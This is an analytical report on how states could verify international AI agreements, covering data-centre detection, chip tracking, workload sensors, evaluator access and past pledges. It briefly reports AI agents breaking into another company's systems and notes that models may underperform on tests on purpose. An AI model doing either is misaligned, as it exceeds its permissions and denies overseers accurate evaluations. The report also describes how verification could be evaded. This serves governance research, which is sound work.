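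Historians can sometimes correct the record much later. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that Japan repeatedly broke the interwar naval treaties and that the United States missed most of the violations. The cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced. They also list the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice its announced weight, but Japan had left the treaties before it began building that ship.

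### Visible promises broken, hidden promises kept

States have broken many promises that were easy to observe. Syria broke its promise not to use chemical weapons, the Soviet Union broke its promise about where to build radars, and the United States broke its promise to lift sanctions on Iran. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) adds that the Soviet Union violated SALT II by encrypting missile test data it was supposed to share. European governments subsidised wheat flour and pasta, and few people thought they had misunderstood the trade rules. The trade agreement of the time let an accused government block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions under it only once.

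In most of these cases the government had reason to expect a weak response, which supports Iklé's point that detection alone does not deter. Unlike with secret drift, other governments could see what had happened and decide what to do. According to Egel and Vaynman, neither SALT II nor the ABM Treaty collapsed over the Soviet violations.

The claim that hard-to-observe promises drift has more trouble explaining the ones that states apparently kept. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, and both it and Russia made large cuts in tactical warheads after 1991. Much of this probably happened because the states had little temptation to break their promises, but defenders of the claim could say the same of any promise that survives. That explanation deserves weight only if there is evidence of low temptation besides the compliance itself. Both cases have such evidence, because officials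 at the time had their own reasons to get rid of the weapons.

Iran's promise not to design a nuclear weapon and Russia's restraint on deployed warheads after inspections stopped are better tests, because both states might have gained from cheating. But outsiders could not check either promise closely, so neither case offers both a strong temptation to cheat and good evidence of compliance.

The comparisons that support the claim also have weaknesses. North Korea may have cheated with centrifuges because A. Q. Khan was selling them, Russia may have kept to New START because it was less of a burden than the INF Treaty, and tanker owners may have installed tanks because ports could detain their ships. But no rival explanation accounts for all three cases, and in each one the promise that was easier for others to check was kept better. This makes it more likely that observability is a cause,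 though three cases chosen partly because they are well documented cannot show how large its effect is.

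## Which commitments about AI could another state check?

Some promises in an international agreement on AI would be easier to check than others, just as it is easier to check that a named reactor has been shut than that nobody is designing weapons. State A might promise to declare its large data centres, to keep training runs below a certain size, to test each model before release, or to stop research on more powerful methods. State B could find a large data centre by satellite but would struggle to discover what a few researchers were working on.

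According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a State B that wants to check State A's compliance has to verify two things: that what State A declares about its computing is true, and that State A does no undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors face the same two problems with uranium, and call them correctness and completeness.

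A model learns from data during training. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Both normally use many specialised chips. A common unit for comparing these chips is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The main candidate commitments are listed below, roughly from most to least observable.

| Commitment | Visible from outside | Needs cooperation | Maturity in late 2026 |
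|---|---|---|---|
| Location and power of large data centres | Buildings and cooling plant | Electricity records, site visits | In use for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Chip inventories | Factory output, trade and company records | Serial-number checks, location signals from chips | Inspections ready, remote location checks new |
| Declared training runs and training compute | Only the size of the site, which limits the speed of a run | Logs, and rerunning parts of the run | Mostly on paper |
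| What deployed chips are doing | Almost nothing | Sensors, network taps, security features in chips | Laboratory experiments and pilots |
| Test results for a model | Behaviour of models open to the public | Access to the model, and proof that it is the one in use | Tests exist, but their meaning is disputed |
| Security of model weights | Little, unless a theft comes to light | Security audits | Audits possible, but cannot prove that no copy exists |
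| Internal safety practice | Published policies, accidents, leaks | Resident evaluators, interviews, records | Mostly proposals |
| Algorithmic research | Publications, hiring, leaks | Interviews, code reviews, auditors | Mostly untested ideas |

The wording of a commitment could make it easier or harder to check. For example, a promise to test models that anyone can use is easier to check than a promise about models used only inside the company.

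### Buildings and chips

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a site has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

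The 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research, which used a program to sort satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that State A, if it tried, could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

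Electricity records would help, but State B would need State A's power companies to hand them over. Even then, a small site would be hard to pick out. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these.

In a chip inventory, new chips are easier to track because production depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has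 identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as a highly effective way to check where American chips end up, but an intrusive and expensive one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls inspection "currently deployable" but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Inspectors need only check a sample of the chips. If State A had replaced one chip in a hundred with a dummy, checking 300 at random would find at least one dummy 95 per cent of the time.

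That assumes inspectors can tell a dummy server from a working one. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and that their hosts are who they claim to be.

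A cheaper method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective and not invasive. However, export enforcement does not yet use it, and it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that the method also depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

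### How large is a training run?

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, determines how many chips a run needs:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100-class chips, and the site would draw about 45 MW. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The power estimate assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking.

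| Training compute | H100-class chips for 90 days | Power | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very hard to hide |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Visible unless carefully concealed |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Easily mistaken for another commercial building |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | Hardly distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Four would ban training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals. One state could partly check another's compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ using its own satellites. To check a limit of 10²⁴, it would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on the other state's cooperation. The proposal with the 10²⁴ limit therefore calls for monitoring groups of chips as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s.

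The size of a site limits how fast State A can train a model, but not how much computing it can do in total. With 10,000 chips, State A would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days instead of 90. It could also spread the run over several sites. Seven sites of 4,600 chips would each draw about 6.5 MW, below the level at which satellites can reliably detect them. Together they could finish in 90 days if they lost little time exchanging data. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in such distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Partly for this reason, they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

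Training compute is also a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be as easy to check as before, and every party might comply, but it would no longer prevent the models it was written to prevent. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers failed to limit warheads in much the same way.

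Lowering the limit would restore its purpose, but each reduction would make it easier to break the limit at sites State B can't see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain feasible at lower limits, though at greater cost. Scher and Thiergart add that future rules may have to cover inference and training after a model's main run, and a limit on the main run covers neither.

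### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding the chips does not reveal how State A uses them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. State A keeps records of the run, and State B picks parts at random and has a computer rerun them to see whether the results match. State A won't send its code and data to a rival, so the rerun has to take place on machines that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even when neither state cheats, rerunning an AI calculation does not always give identical results.

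The next step is compute accounting, in which State A shows how its chips were used, until too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so State B can rule one out once it has accounted for 68 per cent of the total. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 0.7 million, so State B would have to account for 99.7 per cent to rule one out. A low threshold therefore makes checking harder even in data centres that State A has declared.

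Sensors could classify the rest without reading any code, because training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software developed using only recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

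The result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. The method also needs complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. Otherwise, it could miss all the hidden training. The test produced only one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate. If that rate held, though, 32,000 chips would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day, so State B would need some way of combining alarms from different chips.

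Kimpson summarises two other experiments from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy by measuring electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent on nine types of chip using the chips' own readings. Both methods did much worse against some disguises they had not been prepared for, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost accuracy.

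Another approach is to record what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that computes hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. State B receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and State A must produce the matching data for a secure facility to examine. If State A had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this. Optical splitters let State A see everything that State B receives, which gives State A the kind of control over foreign sensors that Vaynman considers essential.

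Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a working device, and expect a demonstration model to take a small team a few months. Their design makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work. It also assumes that someone guards the building against unrecorded connections, and it does not cover data centres that State B doesn't know about.

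Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that physically restricts the chips. The chips in each group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything outside the group. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Like separate ballast tanks on an oil tanker, this equipment would prevent violations as well as reveal them. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

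### Designs for a complete system

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others. If each layer missed half of all violations, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss only 1.6 per cent of violations.

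The technical layers, however, are mostly not available yet. Baker and colleagues say that many of the devices do not exist or have not been tested against serious attack, and that a violator could probably get around these layers until research progresses substantially. Under the same assumption, the three human layers alone would miss 12.5 per cent of violations. The real figure could be much higher, because a small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews at once. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it leaves out the run with 320 chips.

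*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin group report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres now, but could after five years. The assessment uses some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training will work with little loss and that algorithms will improve quickly. One of the proposed schemes needs monitoring hardware in every relevant data centre and a jointly checked facility that can analyse secrets without showing them to anyone. Governments would have to pay for both and agree to host them. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years.

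Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied still needed years of research. They were still hopeful because more access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often replace missing technology. But more access also exposes more secrets, so it works best between states with the fewest secrets to protect from each other.

Some of the research has reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that reruns declared work on a rack of H200s fitted with network taps. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, which controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The account comes from the developers and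 gives no results.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn general goals into concrete claims that another country can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat these as complementary. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, more testing, and contact with officials and companies.

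### Tests, weights and safety practice

State B can test any model that State A's companies offer to the public. It can't tell from outside whether a company uses a more capable version internally. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure that the test examines the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what matters.

Cryptography and secure hardware could help with the first two. According to Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer a version of this for less sensitive work, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

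An authentic test result may still reveal little about a model. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem.

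A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. A copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights would pass through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. Inspectors could examine locks, guards and network connections, but they could not prove that no copy had ever left. They would also learn how State A protects its most valuable models, so the transparency–security trade-off is severe. State A has its own reasons to keep its weights from thieves, so any drift would probably come more from cost and carelessness than from a plan to cheat.

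Promises about internal safety practice include investigating warning signs and halting a project when a model behaves dangerously. Outsiders see published policies, and sometimes accidents. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' self-reports do not replace external checks. An evaluator stationed at the company could see much more. As a precedent, the US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

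The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees while a model is being trained. American regulations do not require this. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a company.

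Governments may know little about their own AI companies' safety practices, let alone a rival's. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026 that leading AI companies in the United States and China were not supplying the information that an incident-reporting channel would need. No US federal law specifically required companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thinks both governments would have to introduce reporting at home before they could notify each other.

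### Algorithmic research

Research on better algorithms is the nearest equivalent of State A's secret weapons design. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

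Two facts make the research somewhat easier to observe. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Also, few people can advance the field, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on this research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on governments enforcing the ban, and a government running a secret project would not enforce it against itself.

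Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, international search warrants, auditors inside companies and software that checks code for signs of forbidden work. Whistleblowers come first among the measures against secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Some of the other measures are not ready, and some may prove undesirable.

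AI systems may soon do much of this research. Monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But they are easy to copy, they have no families to bring to safety, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

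## How have promises about cyber operations and AI fared so far?

Most of the promises that governments and companies have made about cyber operations and AI are political statements or company pledges, not treaties. No inspectors check them, few carry penalties, and whoever made a pledge can usually rewrite it alone. A broken pledge is therefore weak evidence of how a state would treat a ratified treaty, and a kept pledge may only have described existing plans. But how well outsiders can see what a party is doing does not depend on the legal form of its promise. A foreign government checking an AI treaty would have to look inside many of the companies that have already made voluntary pledges, so the record of past promises can at least show which kinds outsiders have managed to check.

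### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not commit or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for information about attacks, open a hotline and hold high-level talks twice a year. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a similar principle on theft.

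The pledge did not cover spying for political or military purposes. To show that China had broken it, the United States had to establish that intruders had stolen business secrets, that the Chinese government had directed or knowingly supported them, and that the purpose was commercial. If investigators were 80 per cent sure of each point, and the three points were independent, they would be 51 per cent sure of a breach.

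FireEye, an American security company, published the most detailed public measurements from the time in *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report covers 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. American security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

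However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, published a report that traced years of theft to one unit of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. Shortly before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested that Washington was preparing sanctions, a threat that the Council on Foreign Relations thought had worked. The pledge may therefore have partly recorded a change already under way, as von Stein found with currency rules. The exposure, charges and threatened sanctions fit the deterrence argument better, because they made detection and punishment look more likely.

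The hackers may also have become better at hiding. If FireEye had found half of all intrusions in 2014 but only a quarter in 2016, a 90 per cent fall in detected intrusions would mean a real fall of 80 per cent. Evasion could explain the whole decline only if FireEye's detection rate had dropped to a tenth of its earlier level. That seems unlikely, but FireEye mainly saw its own customers' networks, and the hackers could have moved to other victims.

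Even when FireEye found an intruder, it often could not tell who had sent them or why. The 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, with differing amounts of state support. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such files could help an army or a manufacturer, and FireEye could not tell which one they were meant for without knowing who eventually used them. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic.

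American officials later said China had resumed stealing business secrets. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the 2015 pledge allowed. The following month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into technology companies and into firms that manage other companies' networks. The prosecutors alleged that the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said the campaign violated the pledge. China's foreign ministry denied that the government had ever taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets, and accused Washington of fabricating the charges. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

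Washington had its own reasons to make the accusation in 2018, because it was citing technology theft to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. The trade war also gave China less reason to keep the pledge. If the American account is right, China kept the pledge while sanctions seemed likely and relations were tolerable, and then its compliance drifted, roughly as the enforcement view predicts for an obligation that is hard to observe. But most of the public evidence comes from one side, as it does for Moscow's arms control record.

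### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. A company scored one point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

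The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The table also includes a rough judgement, not from the study, of how visible compliance with each commitment would be.

| Commitment | Average score | Would outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Yes, in the products |
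| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | Yes, because the promise is to publish |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% | Partly, but the wording is very broad |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% | Partly, since much of it is confidential |
| Have experts try to make models misbehave | 35% | Only if the company describes the tests |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Yes, and companies like to advertise it |
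| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Yes, because a secret reward attracts nobody |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Hardly |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper scores the software company Palantir inconsistently on this commitment, with zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, since the description could help a thief. This is a mild version of the transparency–security trade-off. But at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each security question, so others could probably disclose more.

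The low score for rewards is harder to explain by secrecy, because a company that pays outsiders to find weaknesses has to tell them about the reward. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero, and some of them probably did fail to act. The 92 per cent score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

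The study cannot show whether promises drift more when they are hard to observe. Because it scores silence as zero, promises that outsiders cannot check will tend to score badly even if every company keeps them. It also does not show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen published their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway as advertising. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is the same selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties.

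Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review. In 2024 she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing models and marking content, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and rewarding outside reports. The two reviews largely agree, though both depend on what companies chose to reveal.

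### From Seoul to Anthropic's change of policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define in its framework what level of risk would be intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

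Anyone can check whether a framework exists. About a dozen companies had published one by the spring of 2025, though several signatories had not. The promise to stop is much harder to check. The company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. An outsider who sees no pause cannot tell whether the company stayed below the threshold or ignored it.

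Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was an open withdrawal rather than drift, because Anthropic published the new policy and anyone could compare it with the old one. The change probably had more to do with competition than with observability. A company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that have promised nothing, whereas a treaty could in principle bind them all.

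### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Because these promises are about access, unlike a promise to pause, the evaluators themselves can report whether the companies are keeping them.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team has six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that they have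 laptops, office space and the company's internal tools. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly when this happens.

These terms resemble managed access under an arms control treaty, and the right to mention removals makes it harder to use them to hide bad news. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly, already had a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should do this work. Even METR will struggle to establish that Anthropic has shown it everything relevant.

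OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under a later, less demanding White House accord. It called these agreements a first phase, so it may still grant the wider access. If it does not, the promise will have narrowed through a common form of self-serving interpretation, in which the company judges itself against the less demanding commitment. Outsiders could at least see the narrowing, because they could compare Altman's words with the agreements within weeks.

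Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

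### Reading the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

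The clause on audits encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An outsider can check whether such a partnership exists, but the clause does not specify how much the auditor may see, who pays, or who reads the results. CNBC found these questions still open in October. A company could satisfy the clause with a brief review by a friendly consultant.

The promises became more precise on 3 December, when US administration officials met the signatories. The dates below come from the White House statement, which the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

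| Promise | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, but not its access unless the contract is public |
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | An announcement, but not the team's authority |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appears |
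| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Only what the company publishes |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, most of which had neither deadlines nor a test of completion. A missing auditor on 1 January would be obvious. The promise of a board meeting is weaker, because a company that aims to hold one and fails has still kept it. All five items concern procedures. An outsider who confirms that a team, an auditor and a committee exist still cannot tell whether the controls achieve their purpose, which is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Companies short of time may well put their effort into the items with dates, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict.

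Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and stressed the need for common auditing standards, which would make different companies' audits comparable. None of the accord's deadlines had arrived when the officials and companies met, so there was no record of compliance by early December.

### An incident line between Washington and Beijing

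Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi's September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, but the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would take place in November. Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits, so the different names matter little. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

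The dialogue began within two months, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in November that the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

It is easy to observe whether officials meet and whether a hotline exists. The 2015 cyber pledge came with promises of this kind, and the two governments held three rounds of talks by the end of 2016. A successor dialogue met in October 2017 and then lapsed as relations worsened. Both sides could see that the meetings had stopped, but neither had promised any penalty for stopping them.

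It is much harder to tell whether a government reports what it should. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the attack had an outside victim, it came to light: Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. If an agent misbehaved entirely inside a Chinese or American laboratory, the other government would probably never learn that it should have received a report. The laboratory's own government might not know either, since American law did not specifically require companies to report such incidents. If no reports came through the channel, that could mean that nothing serious had happened, that a company had told nobody, or that a government had decided not to call.

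## How should an AI agreement be designed around what can be checked?

When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, they apparently agreed to keep humans in control of military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. China's state news agency reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The two countries can't see who makes decisions in each other's command posts, and they have no agreed text to hold each other to.

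A written promise can be almost as hard to check. Suppose State A and State B sign a treaty that says "Parties shall not develop dangerous systems without adequate safeguards." The clause describes what both governments care about, but it doesn't specify when development begins, which systems are dangerous, which safeguards are adequate or who decides.

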